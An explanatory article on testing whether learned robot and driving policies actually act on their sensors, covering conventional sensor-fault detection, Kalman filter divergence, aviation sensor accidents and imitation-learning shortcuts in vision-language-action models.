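# How to verify that robots and self-driving vehicles act on what their sensors report

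## What does it mean for a robot to act on its sensors?

Robots and self-driving vehicles work by feedback. Cameras and other sensors measure the surroundings, a computer chooses a movement, and new measurements show what the movement did. In a growing number of these machines, a large neural network trained on recorded examples chooses the movement. Someone watching the machine often cannot tell whether the network responded to the latest measurement or repeated a pattern it learned in training.

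Suppose a robot arm is told to put a cup on a shelf. Halfway there, the cup slips from the gripper and lands on the table, in plain view of a working camera. The arm still moves to the shelf, opens its gripper over the empty spot and stops. *ReViP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this a false completion, meaning that the robot stops as if it had finished although its camera images show that it has not. In one of the paper's simulated runs, a bottle slipped from the gripper of an arm controlled by a model called π0, and the arm kept to the path it would have taken with the bottle in hand. π0 tends to fail this way, but not every time. On a real arm, it still got a dropped cup into its box in four runs out of ten.

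### How a learned policy runs a robot

A boiler on a timer heats a house for an hour a day whatever the temperature. A thermostat makes the heating depend on a thermometer, so it can make up for an open window. Feedback control means making an action depend on its measured result. The arm in the example had a camera, but it acted like the boiler on a timer because its movements did not depend on what the camera showed of the cup.

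A robot's policy is the rule that turns sensor readings and instructions into actions. An engineer can write a thermostat's policy in one line, but nobody knows how to write one for an arm that must handle cups, bottles and drawers on request, so developers train a network instead. Many now use a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a type that *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces to a 2023 system called RT-2. *FoveaVLA* (2026) describes the common method, in which developers start with a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad range of images and text. They then add a part that outputs movements and train the result on demonstrations.

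A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task, usually by steering the robot remotely. In imitation learning, training adjusts the network until its output matches what the person did in the same situation. π0 learned from about 10,000 hours of robot data.

A VLA model that runs an arm usually takes in camera images, the instruction, and proprioception, meaning the robot's readings of its own body, such as joint angles and gripper opening. The policy is written π(A | I, ℓ, q), a probability distribution over actions A given images I, instruction ℓ and body readings q. For a vehicle, q is replaced by ego state, meaning readings of the vehicle's own motion, such as its speed and recent path. Most of the models that Kadam and Parsa survey receive inputs only from the present moment.

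The model usually outputs an action chunk, a short run of movements predicted together. Chunks help because large models are slow. OpenVLA, a widely used open model, computes about six times a second on a desktop graphics card, while smooth motion needs tens of commands a second. *PREM* (Huang, Zhang and Xie, 2026) describes how the robot executes the first part of a chunk, reads its sensors again and computes the next chunk. Between readings, it moves without new sensor data. GR00T N1, a model for humanoid robots, predicts 16 actions at a time and carries out 120 a second, so a whole chunk lasts about an eighth of a second. If the cup falls just after a reading, even a perfect policy will continue its planned movements for that long. But an arm that gets all the way to the shelf has read its sensors many times since the cup fell.

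Training also gives a policy learned priors, which are tendencies it has before any particular sensor reading comes in. For example, the policy tends to lift the arm after the gripper closes and then move it toward the shelf.

### Three failures that look alike

An onlooker who sees the gripper open over an empty shelf knows that something went wrong but little else. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, discuss a similar case in which a gripper closes without securing a cup. They write that the event "records an outcome, not its cause".

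The sensor may be wrong. A camera can go black, or it can freeze and keep delivering an old picture in which the cup is still between the fingers. Freezing is worse because the picture looks normal. In the trials in *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026), arms with a frozen wrist camera almost never finished the task, whether or not the policy also received body readings. A policy that receives one frame at a time can tell a frozen picture from a still scene only if the joint angles disagree with the arm's position in the picture.

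The sensor can also be right while the network misreads it. For example, the picture may show a white cup that has fallen onto a white table, half hidden behind the arm. The network converts the picture into numbers, which may then contain no usable information about the fallen cup, or may match those for a cup in the gripper.

Finally, the sensor may report the fallen cup correctly and the network may encode it correctly, but the reading has no effect on the robot's movement, which is exactly the same as it would be with the cup still in hand. This failure is the hardest to find by inspecting parts, because the camera and the network's vision both pass their checks.

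A robot's behaviour alone seldom shows whether it misread a sensor or didn't use it. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) put alphabet soup where the salad dressing had been and told a simulated arm to pick up the salad dressing. It picked up the soup. They suspect that the policy replayed a familiar movement, but the trial can't show whether the policy mistook the soup for the dressing or moved without using the object's identity at all. Better visual training would help only in the first case.

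### Sensor grounding

The arm at the shelf lacks sensor grounding. An action is grounded in a sensor if it changes appropriately when the relevant sensed fact changes and all else stays fixed. For example, two runs might have the same instruction, joint angles and gripper opening, with camera images that differ only in whether the cup is in the gripper or on the table. A grounded policy moves the arm toward the shelf if the image shows the cup in the gripper, and back toward the cup if the image shows it on the table.

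A robot acts on a fact its sensors report if that fact causes its behaviour, meaning that the robot would have behaved differently had that fact alone been different. Watching a single run cannot show this. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) gives a clear positive example, using a model whose inputs include video of earlier events. The experimenters edited only the earlier video and kept the model, the instruction, the current image and the robot's state the same. When they replaced a magenta cue with a red one, the arm grasped the red block. In another task, they replaced a demonstration that began with a move forward with one that began with a move to the right, and the robot moved right. Using a different recording of the same first move did not change the robot's behaviour.

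That last check tests whether an action stays the same when a change is irrelevant, which is also part of acting "appropriately". A policy that reacts to everything in the picture is no better grounded than one that reacts to nothing. The benchmark study *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* finds that high-scoring models fail in both ways, because their behaviour doesn't change when the meaning does but breaks down after trivial changes in the surroundings.

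Grounding is also specific to a particular fact and a particular action. The claim that a robot "uses its camera" is too broad to test, because an arm may adjust its reach to the cup's position and still close its gripper when there is no cup. The word has another meaning in robotics, as when Gao and colleagues use "semantic grounding" for linking words in an instruction to things in the scene. A robot can match the word "cup" to the right object every time and still move its gripper to the shelf after failing to pick up the cup.

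### Why a good success rate does not establish it

Developers usually report how often a robot completes its tasks, most often on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Scores on LIBERO are very high. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested six models, and their success rates ranged from 96.5 to 98.1 percent.

Zhou and colleagues point out that LIBERO's test tasks repeat its training tasks, with starting positions shifted too little for the eye to notice. If the bottle always stands in the same place, an arm that senses where the bottle is and an arm that goes to its usual spot will make the same movement and earn the same score. Their movements differ only when the bottle isn't in its usual spot. When Zhou and colleagues removed the bottle, the arm still reached for that spot and closed its gripper.

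For π0.5, the successor to π0, Huang and colleagues report 96.9 percent on standard LIBERO but only 25.7 percent when the objects are in new positions. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists the same model at 84.6 percent on LIBERO-Plus, a test that varies camera angle, the robot's starting pose, the wording of instructions, lighting, background, sensor noise and object layout. The model's score therefore depends heavily on which conditions the testers choose to vary.

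A low score shows that the high score depended on a familiar layout, but it does not show that the robot ignored the object's new position. The arm may have moved towards the object but failed to complete an unfamiliar reach. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural* attributes one weakness of its model to a limited ability to adapt movements to placements outside the training data. According to *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, overall success rates cannot determine whether a shortfall comes from planning, control or recovery.

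Recorded driving data make it hard to tell whether a model acts on its sensors. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) observe that hazards, the car's speed, the road and the driver's reactions all vary together in ordinary traffic, which makes it hard to separate their effects on a model's plan. Recordings also rarely include the more informative case of a car closing in on a stationary obstacle, because human drivers avoid it. Using a strict filter, Cercola and colleagues found only a handful of such frames in nuScenes, a large public collection of recorded drives. A model that mostly extends the car's recent motion could therefore score well on data like these, and the score would not show what the model does when the lane is blocked.

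### Three questions that locate the failure

Once the sensor itself has passed its checks, Cercola and colleagues ask three things about the model behind it.

A fact is available inside the model if someone can recover it from the network's internal representation, usually by training a small decoder on that representation. This often works. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that simple linear readouts recover information about the robot's state from two families of VLA model, with accuracy that varies between models and features. If no decoder finds the fallen cup, a misreading is the likely explanation, although a better decoder might still find it. If a decoder does find the cup, the policy may still not use that information, because the decoder is the researcher's tool and not part of the policy. Cercola and colleagues attach this caveat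 to their own result. Testing whether the policy uses the information requires altering something and watching how the robot moves. *Observing and Controlling Features* reports that adjusting the internal representation can steer the robot's behaviour. That establishes a link from representation to action, but the link from sensor to representation needs a separate test.

To act correctly on its sensors, a robot needs a model that can produce the right action, which Cercola and colleagues call action-side sufficiency. An arm whose demonstrations never included picking a cup up off the table may be unable to make that movement, even if its network has encoded the fallen cup well. Cercola and colleagues tested a driving model for this ability by feeding the requirement to stop directly into the process that generates its path. Without any change to its weights, the model produced plans that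 braked in time wherever there was still room to stop.

Action authority is how much a robot's action changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed. It comes in degrees. A car may brake for an obstacle, but too weakly or too late to avoid hitting it. In the driving model that Cercola and colleagues studied, information about the obstacle was available and braking was possible, yet the planned speed depended mainly on the car's previous speed. When a robot fails to respond properly even though the information is available and the right action is possible, the remaining explanation is weak authority. The arm with the fallen cup may be an example, but the opening scene alone isn't enough to tell.

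### When a prior should win

A system must combine its measurements with prior knowledge, as Gao and colleagues say, so a learned prior is not in itself a defect. Readings are noisy and arrive late, and the arm can hide the cup from the camera just as the fingers close. A controller that followed every reading exactly would twitch at each flicker in the picture, and one with no expectations would have to stop whenever something blocked the view.

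People also combine what they sense with what they expect. In tennis, vision gives only a rough estimate of where the ball is, and *Predictive Processing in Sport and Exercise Science* describes how players weight that estimate and their expectations by how reliable each is. Against a long-time training partner, players have more precise expectations and rely on them more. *Towards a neuro-computational account of prism adaptation* applies this account to pointing movements, where the nervous system predicts the result of a movement before sensory feedback arrives and then combines the prediction with the feedback.

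Robots can also benefit from using other information when a sensor fails. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, when the camera that views the whole scene went black, π0.5 completed nine out of ten runs with proprioception (readings of the robot's own body) and none out of ten without it. The arm relied on those readings and learned habit while it lacked that camera's view, so it would be unreasonable to fault it for not acting on the camera.

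The robot should have acted on the picture of the cup on the table, because the picture was clear and current and showed that the cup was not where the robot expected it, which was the one fact the task depended on. If the picture had been black, carrying on to the shelf might have been the best available guess. Anyone testing grounding therefore has to specify how good a reading the robot receives, or they will count sensible reliance on a prior as a failure. In many conventional controllers, engineers set the balance between prediction and measurement as an explicit number, which they can inspect and correct. A VLA model, now typically a network of three to seven billion parameters, has no such number for them to inspect.

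## How do engineers catch a conventional controller that misreads or ignores a sensor?

Engineers write a conventional controller's rule themselves, so they know where each sensor reading enters the calculation and how much it changes the output, but they can't know when a sensor will fail. In *Sensor Failure Detection for Jet Engines*, a NASA survey of nearly fifteen years of work on catching these failures, Merrill (1988) counts sensors among the least reliable parts of an engine's control system. All the methods compare a reading with something else, such as a physical limit, an earlier reading, a second sensor or a prediction, and the failures a method misses depend on which comparison it uses.

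### Checks on a single sensor

Suppose a small delivery vehicle measures the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead ten times a second, up to 50 m. A range check rejects readings below 0 or above 50 m, which catches a broken wire that drives the signal to an impossible value. A rate check rejects changes faster than physically possible. If nothing on the route closes on the vehicle at more than 30 m/s, the distance to any one obstacle cannot fall by more than 3 m between readings.

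Rate checks suit quantities that cannot jump, such as the speed of a heavy rotor. They can do harm when applied to the distance to the nearest obstacle. If a child steps out from behind a parked van, that distance drops suddenly, and a rate check might throw out the correct reading.

Merrill divides sensor failures into hard ones, where the reading is out of range or far off, and soft ones, where the error is small or grows slowly. Range and rate checks are simple and reliable, but they catch only hard failures, so they miss a sensor that reads half a metre too far.

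A single odd reading is a poor reason to switch off a sensor. In the earliest engine system that Merrill describes, from 1974, the computer treated a sensor as failed only after four consecutive changes in its reading exceeded the rate limit. It then replaced the lost reading with an estimate from a stored table. On a test stand, an engine with both its sensors failed still reached 87 percent of full thrust, but the operators had to allow 30 seconds for it to accelerate instead of 3.

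A stuck-value check flags a reading that has stopped changing. Real measurements carry some noise, so the last digits from a working sensor usually keep changing even when the vehicle is parked, and two raw images from a working camera almost never match in every pixel. The check could catch a frozen wrist camera without using the policy. It can miss a jammed mechanical part whose electronics still add noise, and it raises false alarms on coarse sensors that round every reading to the same number.

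### Old data that look new

A sensor can work perfectly while the computer acts on an old reading, because something between them has lost, delayed or repeated a message. AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that publishes shared software standards, specifies a set of protections for messages inside a car. The sender adds a counter that goes up by one with each message, an identifier for the type of data, and a checksum calculated from the contents. The receiver checks all three:

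- If the counter has not changed, the data are old.
- If the counter has skipped a few numbers, some messages are missing, and the receiver tolerates this up to a set limit.
- If the checksum does not match, the contents changed on the way.
- If the identifier is wrong, the message is not the one the receiver expected.

A message counter can miss a steady delay, because messages that each arrive half a second late still arrive in order. A time stamp exposes the delay if it records when the sensor took the measurement and if the sensor's and controller's clocks agree. When a vehicle is approaching a parked car at 5 m/s, a reading half a second old puts the car 2.5 m farther away than it is.

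These protections cover only the transmission from sender to receiver. If a camera chip freezes and the sending program keeps attaching new counter values and time stamps to the same picture, every message passes, and only a check on the picture itself can reveal the fault.

Checks also have to work within what AUTOSAR calls the fault-tolerant time interval, the longest a fault can last before it creates a hazard. The system must detect the fault and react to it within that interval. On the delivery vehicle, a rule that waits for four bad readings in a row uses 0.4 seconds of that time.

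### A second sensor, and a third

Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off on 29 October 2018. All 189 people on board died, according to ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain* (2019), a notice from the Australian investigators who helped analyse the flight recorders. The aircraft had a software function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, was too high. Above a certain angle, a wing stalls and loses lift. A vane on each side of the nose measured the angle of attack.

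Indonesia's final report listed nine contributing factors. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) quotes one of them, that Boeing had designed MCAS to rely on a single angle-of-attack sensor. According to AVweb's *Lion Air*, that sensor had a calibration error that maintenance had not caught. A constant offset can pass every check on a single sensor because the reading stays within limits and still responds to the aircraft's movements.

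The aircraft had readings from both vanes, and comparing them would have exposed the error. Its two flight control computers took turns, and according to Code7700, an aviation training site, each could access the other's data, but the design did not let it use them. That left the pilots as the remaining safeguard. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Boeing followed US guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the crew took longer, and MCAS activated repeatedly.

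A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. In its comments on the Ethiopian report, the BEA, France's air accident investigator, said that the left vane gave false readings shortly after take-off and that MCAS then activated. The BEA concluded that something, most likely a bird, had struck the vane, as Fear of Landing's *The BEA Weighs In* describes. The false readings in the two crashes had different physical causes, but in both aircraft one bad sensor was enough to make MCAS push the nose down.

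When two sensors measuring the same quantity disagree, their readings alone don't show which one is wrong. Merrill describes two systems, one for the PW2037 airliner engine and one for NASA's F-8 research aircraft, that resolve this with an estimate calculated from other measurements. The computer first compares the two sensors. If they differ, it compares each with the estimate and keeps using the one that fits.

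With three sensors, the computer can take the middle value. If they read 4.1, 4.2 and 15 degrees, the middle value is 4.2, so the faulty sensor has almost no effect. This voting catches both small and large errors and needs no model of the aircraft.

### When the wrong sensors agree

Voting works if sensors fail independently. Suppose each sensor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a flight. If failures are independent, two particular sensors would fail together once in a million flights. But if 5 percent of failures are common-cause failures, meaning that their cause also disables the other sensor, the pair fails together about once in 20,000 flights, which is fifty times as often.

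On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 took off from Perpignan, France, on an end-of-lease check flight. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft with high-pressure water, probably without properly masking the three angle-of-attack sensors, and water had entered at least two of them. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the BEA's final report, this water froze soon after the aircraft reached about 32,000 feet. The ice locked the vanes of the first two sensors at 4.2 and 3.7 degrees, which are normal values for cruising flight. Neither vane moved again, according to the BEA's *Information Sheet I*.

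The pilots did not know about the ice. At about 4,000 feet, they slowed the aircraft to check that its automatic stall protection would step in, although the manual required at least 10,000 feet. The protection would trigger only at a high angle of attack, and it never triggered because two sensors still showed a cruise angle. The third sensor, which could still move, set off the stall warning at 99 knots. The captain added thrust and pushed the nose down, but the automatic trim had already moved the horizontal stabiliser to its full nose-up position, and he did not reset it by hand. The recording ended 62 seconds after the first warning. All seven people on board died. The investigators also blamed the crew's lack of training for check flights and poor coordination in the cockpit.

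In 2014, two of the three vanes on an Airbus A321 froze as it climbed over Spain, and their readings were too high. When the crew switched off the autopilot, the two vanes read 4.5 degrees, above the limit of 4.2, so the protection pushed the nose down. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*, the third sensor was working correctly, but the flight computer disregarded it because its values conflicted with the others. The fault message named the third sensor. The crew switched off the unit connected to it, which changed nothing, and technicians on the ground later suggested that the other two had frozen.

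A fourth vane of the same design might have frozen too. To protect against a shared cause of failure, engineers need a different kind of measurement or a calculation that does not use the vanes.

### Comparing a sensor with a prediction

Extra sensors add cost and weight. Merrill's survey mostly covers an alternative called analytical redundancy, which uses a model of the engine and readings from its other sensors to calculate what a given sensor should read. The residual is the difference between the actual and predicted readings. A large residual means that the sensor and the model disagree.

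The simplest way to get one is a parity relation, an equation between measurements that should come to zero when all of them are right. If the delivery vehicle drives at speed v towards a parked car, the distance d should shrink by v × Δt in each time step Δt:

d(now) − d(before) + v × Δt = 0

If a vehicle is approaching an object at 5 m/s and measures the distance ten times a second, each reading should be 0.5 m shorter than the last. If the distance sensor freezes, its next reading will be 0.5 m longer than the speed predicts. But a speed sensor that reads 5 m/s while the vehicle stands still produces the same 0.5 m mismatch, so this check alone cannot show which sensor failed. Engineers therefore use several checks, each leaving out different sensors, and identify the faulty sensor by seeing which checks fail.

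A parity relation might also have revealed the ice in the angle-of-attack vanes at Perpignan. In steady flight through still air, the angle of attack is roughly the pitch of the nose minus the angle of climb. When the stall warning sounded, the nose was 18.6 degrees up, so the vanes' reading of about 4 degrees would be right only if the aircraft was climbing at more than 14 degrees. A computer can check the climb angle from altitude and speed, a calculation that ice in the vanes cannot affect.

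An observer is a model that runs alongside the real system and receives the same commands. At each step it predicts the next reading, subtracts the prediction from the actual reading to get the residual, and then moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading. Merrill describes a version, called a detection filter, in which each type of failure changes the residuals in its own fixed direction, so the pattern identifies the faulty part. In simulations of the F100, a fighter engine, this method detected changes of 2 to 5 percent in one or more measurements. An observer can still miss a slow drift if it corrects its estimate using only the drifting sensor, because the estimate drifts too and the residual stays small.

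These methods also depend on the model. If the parked car starts to pull away, the parity relation fails even though both sensors are right. Merrill reports that errors in an engine model appear as a steady offset in the residuals, which can look like a faulty sensor. One group he surveys therefore ranked parity relations by how well they tolerate model errors and used the most reliable ones first.

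### A Kalman filter worked by hand

A Kalman filter is an observer that recalculates at every step how much weight to give the measurement. Along with its estimate it keeps a variance, which is the average squared error it expects. Suppose the vehicle's filter predicts that an obstacle is 10.0 m away, with a variance P of 0.04 m², so that a typical error is 0.2 m. The sensor reads 10.9 m, and its noise has a variance R of 0.05 m². The weight on the measurement, called the gain, is

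K = P / (P + R) = 0.04 / 0.09 = 0.44

The filter adds 0.44 of the 0.9 m residual to its prediction, so the new estimate is 10.0 + 0.44 × 0.9 = 10.4 m. This is slightly closer to the prediction than to the reading because the prediction had the smaller variance.

The same numbers show how large a residual to expect. If P and R are correct, residuals have a variance of P + R = 0.09 m², so a typical one is 0.3 m. The residual test divides the squared residual by that variance:

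0.9² / 0.09 = 9.0

If the model is right and the errors follow a bell curve, this number stays below 3.84 for 95 percent of readings, and a value of 9.0 or higher would occur by chance about once in 370 readings. The test does not show whether the sensor or the prediction is at fault.

One healthy reading in twenty exceeds the 3.84 limit, so at ten readings a second, a false alarm occurs every two seconds on average. Engineers can raise the limit or wait for several alarms in a row, but then they catch real faults later or miss small ones. The Space Shuttle's designers faced the same tradeoff when they set thresholds for comparing its redundant sensors, and the choice was extremely difficult, according to an account from the NASA Office of Logic Design.

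### Filter divergence

Now suppose the filter has become overconfident, meaning its computed variance is far smaller than its real error justifies. The prediction is still 10.0 m and the reading 10.9 m, but P is 0.0001 m² instead of 0.04 m². The gain falls to 0.0001 / 0.0501, or about 0.002. The estimate moves by less than 2 mm, so the filter almost ignores the sensor.

The residual test still raises an alarm. The residual is still 0.9 m, but its expected variance is now 0.0501 m², so the test statistic is about 16.2, even further above the limit. A low gain does not prevent the test from detecting a large residual, because the residual is calculated before the gain is applied.

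A filter gets into this state when its model leaves out something that can change. Suppose the vehicle is parked and its filter's model treats everything ahead as fixed. Each new reading reduces the filter's computed error, and its estimate is in effect the average of all the readings so far. A pedestrian walks towards the vehicle from 30 m away at 1 m/s. After ten seconds and 100 readings, the pedestrian is 20 m away, but the filter's estimate is about 25 m, with a computed typical error of 2 cm. As the pedestrian keeps walking, the real error grows while the computed one shrinks. Leaving sensor noise aside, the residual test would have exceeded its limit by the tenth reading.

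Engineers call this filter divergence, and they encountered it in early uses of Kalman filters to track missiles and work out spacecraft orbits. *Modeling Errors in Kalman Filters*, a report from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, compares the variance a filter computes with its actual variance when the engineer has assumed the wrong amount of noise. *An analysis of the divergence problem in the Kalman filter* (Price, 1968) derives a step-by-step formula for the actual error when the model of motion, the noise figures or both are wrong, and gives conditions under which that error stays bounded. Researchers distinguish true divergence, where the error grows without limit, from apparent divergence, where it levels off at a value much larger than the filter computes. By 1979, the subject was standard enough to have its own section in Anderson and Moore's textbook.

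Engineers usually fix this by adding process noise, a fixed amount of variance at every step to account for whatever the filter's model leaves out. In the example, adding about 0.018 m² per step holds P at 0.04 and the gain at 0.44 however long the filter runs. The estimate then trails the pedestrian by a little over 0.1 m instead of 5 m, but it is noisier when nothing is moving.

Engineers can also make the filter give old readings less weight, have it estimate the noise from its residuals as it runs, or add the missing motion to the model. They often guard against stray measurements by discarding every reading that fails the residual test, but this makes divergence worse because it removes the readings that could correct the estimate.

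### Testing the checks themselves

The checks are also software and can be wrong, so engineers test them by fault injection, which means causing a fault on purpose and watching how the system responds. In the 1974 engine tests, the experimenters made sensors fail while the engine was changing speed at half power. For the F-8 aircraft, *Reliable dual-redundant sensor failure detection and identification* describes tests that simulated failures in real time and tests that added failures to data from a real flight. The second method includes the noise of a real flight without endangering a pilot. *Turbofan engine demonstration of sensor failure detection* reports tests on a full-scale F100 engine, including the smallest sensor failures its algorithm could detect.

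Fault injection can also reveal that a controller ignores a sensor. If engineers add a metre to the distance reading and the brake command stays the same, the controller is not using that reading in that situation. However, engineers can inject only the faults they think of. A test programme that makes one vane fail at a time would not have covered two vanes freezing together.

Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that engineers' checks detect, weighted by how often each failure happens. Here is a calculation for the vehicle's distance sensor, with invented failure rates.

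| Dangerous fault | Failures per billion hours | Check added | Failures it detects | Total coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken wire, impossible value | 400 | Range limit | 400 | 40% |
| Frozen value | 200 | Stuck-value check | 200 | 60% |
| Lost or repeated messages | 200 | Message counter | 200 | 80% |
| Slow drift or offset | 200 | Comparison with a second sensor | 180 | 98% |

Functional-safety standards use coverage figures like this one as evidence about hardware, but the figure depends on the list of faults and their estimated rates. If the list omits a shared cause that affects both sensors, the calculation still gives 98 percent. AUTOSAR therefore requires users of its message checks to show that the detection is good enough for their own system.

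Coverage of a sensor's faults also doesn't measure whether the controller uses a healthy reading, so engineers have to examine the controller to find out.

### What engineers can read from the design

In the Kalman example, an engineer can read both the weight given to the sensor and the residual, which is the difference between the sensor's reading and the filter's prediction. The engineer can then calculate how much the sensor affects the braking. If a simple rule changes the braking by 0.5 m/s² for each metre of estimated distance, a weight of 0.44 and a residual of 0.9 m change it by 0.5 × 0.44 × 0.9, or about 0.2 m/s². With the overconfident filter, the change is only about 0.0009 m/s², so the sensor has lost nearly all of its action authority.

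Someone has to check how a controller uses its sensors and act on what they find. On the 737 MAX, for example, the use of a single sensor was a design choice that engineers could have read in the specification.

A network trained end to end, from camera images to movements, has no single gain for its camera. It also has no residual to test unless its developers add a prediction of what the camera should show next. Developers can calculate how the action would respond to a tiny change in each pixel, but a fallen cup changes thousands of pixels by large amounts, and adding up a network's responses to tiny changes does not reliably predict its response to a large one.

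A second camera would not help the arm that continues to the shelf without its cup, because both cameras would show the cup on the table. Engineers can add a run-time check around the network, but they first need a separate source for what should be in the gripper.

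## Why would a learned policy leave its sensors unused?

Imitation learning trains a policy to match the demonstrator's next action, regardless of what information the policy uses. People drive and handle objects smoothly, so their next action usually continues the last one. A policy that detects the machine's current motion can therefore match most of a demonstration by continuing that motion, without using information about what is in front of the machine.

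### How to score 97 percent without looking

Suppose developers train a driving policy on three recordings with 100 frames in total. Each recording starts with the car cruising and ends with it braking for an obstacle. At every frame, the policy must choose between cruising and braking. The driver starts to brake in three frames, one per recording, and repeats the previous frame's action in the other 97.

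A policy that always repeats the previous action is right in 97 of 100 frames. A policy that uses its sensors but chooses the wrong action in one frame in twenty is right in 95, so training would favour the policy that ignores its sensors. That policy's three errors all fall on the frames where braking begins, which are the only frames where the right action depends on detecting an obstacle.

A policy that only repeats the previous action can do well on recorded drives without using its sensors. In the recordings, the previous action is always the driver's, so once the driver starts to brake, the policy copies the braking and gets the remaining frames right. On the road, the previous action is the policy's own, so if it is cruising, it keeps cruising and would hit every obstacle.

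A policy can copy its past actions without being given a record of them, because other inputs reveal them. Two successive images show whether a car is slowing down. Its speed readings show this too, so some driving planners can score well on recordings without using cameras. Similarly, when a robot arm's readings of its own position show the gripper closed at table height, the demonstrations nearly always continue with a lift.

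Copying is also easier to learn, because it can require only a single number, such as speed, while detecting an obstacle requires recognizing a pattern across thousands of pixels. Once the policy can copy, little error remains for training its vision. Suppose, as a simplification, that the network adds a contribution from the speed reading to one from the camera, that the correct total is 1, and that training adjusts each contribution in proportion to the remaining error. The error is 1 at the start and 0.03 once the speed contribution reaches 0.97, so training then adjusts the camera's contribution only 3 percent as strongly as at the start. The error stays large in the frames where braking begins, but they make up only three in every hundred.

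### Early evidence, from 2019 and 2020

Researchers first documented this shortcut in networks much smaller than today's. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. Its braking then matches the recordings well, but on the road the light comes on only after the car brakes, so the network has no cue to start braking.

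The researchers tested the idea on two simple control tasks and three Atari games. They trained networks with the same design and demonstrations, but gave only some of them the previous action as an extra input. In the games, this input was a number drawn on the screen. The networks with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward as the others or never earned it. In Pong, the network that saw the number predicted held-out demonstrations better but played worse.

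These experiments show that networks will take the shortcut, but not how often it arises in practice, because the researchers added the previous action on purpose. De Haan and colleagues cite a more natural case from an earlier team's driving results. A policy that received the car's recent path predicted recorded driving better than one without it. But when the two policies drove, the one with the recent path covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied widely.

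Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a shortcut that nobody had introduced on purpose. Their simulated car received a camera image, its own speed and a navigation command. In the training data, a car waiting at a red light almost always stays still in the next frame, so the network linked low speed with not accelerating. The car stopped too often and had trouble starting again, which they call the inertia problem. They kept the speed input, because a single image doesn't show how fast the car is moving, but also trained the network to predict speed from the image. This pushed it to pick up visual cues such as free space and traffic lights.

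They also warn that more data can make such a policy worse if common behaviour accumulates faster than rare reactions. In the toy example, adding 900 frames of cruising would raise the copying policy's score from 97 to 99.7 percent.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, measured the copying directly. They trained policies to imitate experts at moving six simulated bodies, giving each policy the joint positions at two successive moments. They then trained a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. For all six bodies, the network predicted the policy's actions more accurately than the expert's. For a one-legged hopper, its error on the policy's actions was about an eighth of its error on the expert's. A two-legged walker kept its right knee straight when it should have bent it, and fell.

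Their remedy removes information about the previous action from the network's internal representation, except for what the correct next action would reveal anyway. In one version, this made the hopper's errors on held-out demonstrations about ten times larger, yet the hopper earned more than twice the reward. Accuracy on recordings and performance in use can therefore move in opposite directions. The remedy did not significantly improve policies that worked from camera images.

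DAgger, an older method that asks an expert what to do in situations the policy itself has reached, did better on several bodies when it could ask the expert 1,000 times. In the toy example, the expert would brake in frames where the policy had kept cruising, so copying would no longer score well.

### When body readings crowd out the camera

Robot arms can develop the same problem when their policies receive proprioceptive readings, such as the gripper's position, angle and opening. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, compared policies that received only camera images with policies that also received these readings. Adding the readings lowered the success rate in all eight simulated tasks, for example from 63 to 49 percent in picking a cube out of a bin. The objects' positions changed on each run, and only the camera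 images showed where they were.

To find out when the extra readings did harm, the researchers had the camera-only policy assemble two parts, but for ten time steps they substituted actions from the policy that also received those readings. The switch made little difference while the arm was moving steadily, but it noticeably lowered success when the arm had to find the base or fit the parts together. Those moments may just be harder, so this test alone does not show that the second policy failed to use its camera.

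In a second test, the researchers froze the visual part of the network and trained a new output stage to choose actions from its features alone. The combination succeeded in 61 percent of assembly runs, and in 45 percent when the parts were in positions outside the training range. After the researchers changed how they trained the network, the figures rose to 74 and 69 percent. The original training had therefore left the network's vision weaker than it could have been.

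The policies did better than the camera-only ones in all eight tasks once training slowed down learning from proprioception, the arm's readings of its own body, at moments when the arm's motion was about to change. Proprioception is therefore useful, and the harm came from how training divided the learning between it and the camera input. *Blackout vs. Freeze* also found that proprioception keeps an arm working when a camera goes black.

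Lu and colleagues found the same pattern in Octo, a pretrained robot model. Across four tasks, the model averaged 83 percent with images alone, 73 percent with body readings added and 90 percent with the changed training. Octo was the only pretrained model they tested, so the size of the effect in newer models such as π0.5 is uncertain.

### What foundation models change

A foundation model can recognise far more objects than those early networks could, but the part of the policy that outputs movements still has to learn to use that information. Jia, Yang and colleagues observed in *GuidedVLA* that this part often picks up on background textures and camera artefacts. They trained some of its attention heads, which select the inputs it draws on, to focus on the object involved in the task. This alone raised π0's score on LIBERO-Plus from 68.2 to 73.4 percent, and adding guidance on depth and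 the stage of the task raised it to 75.4 percent.

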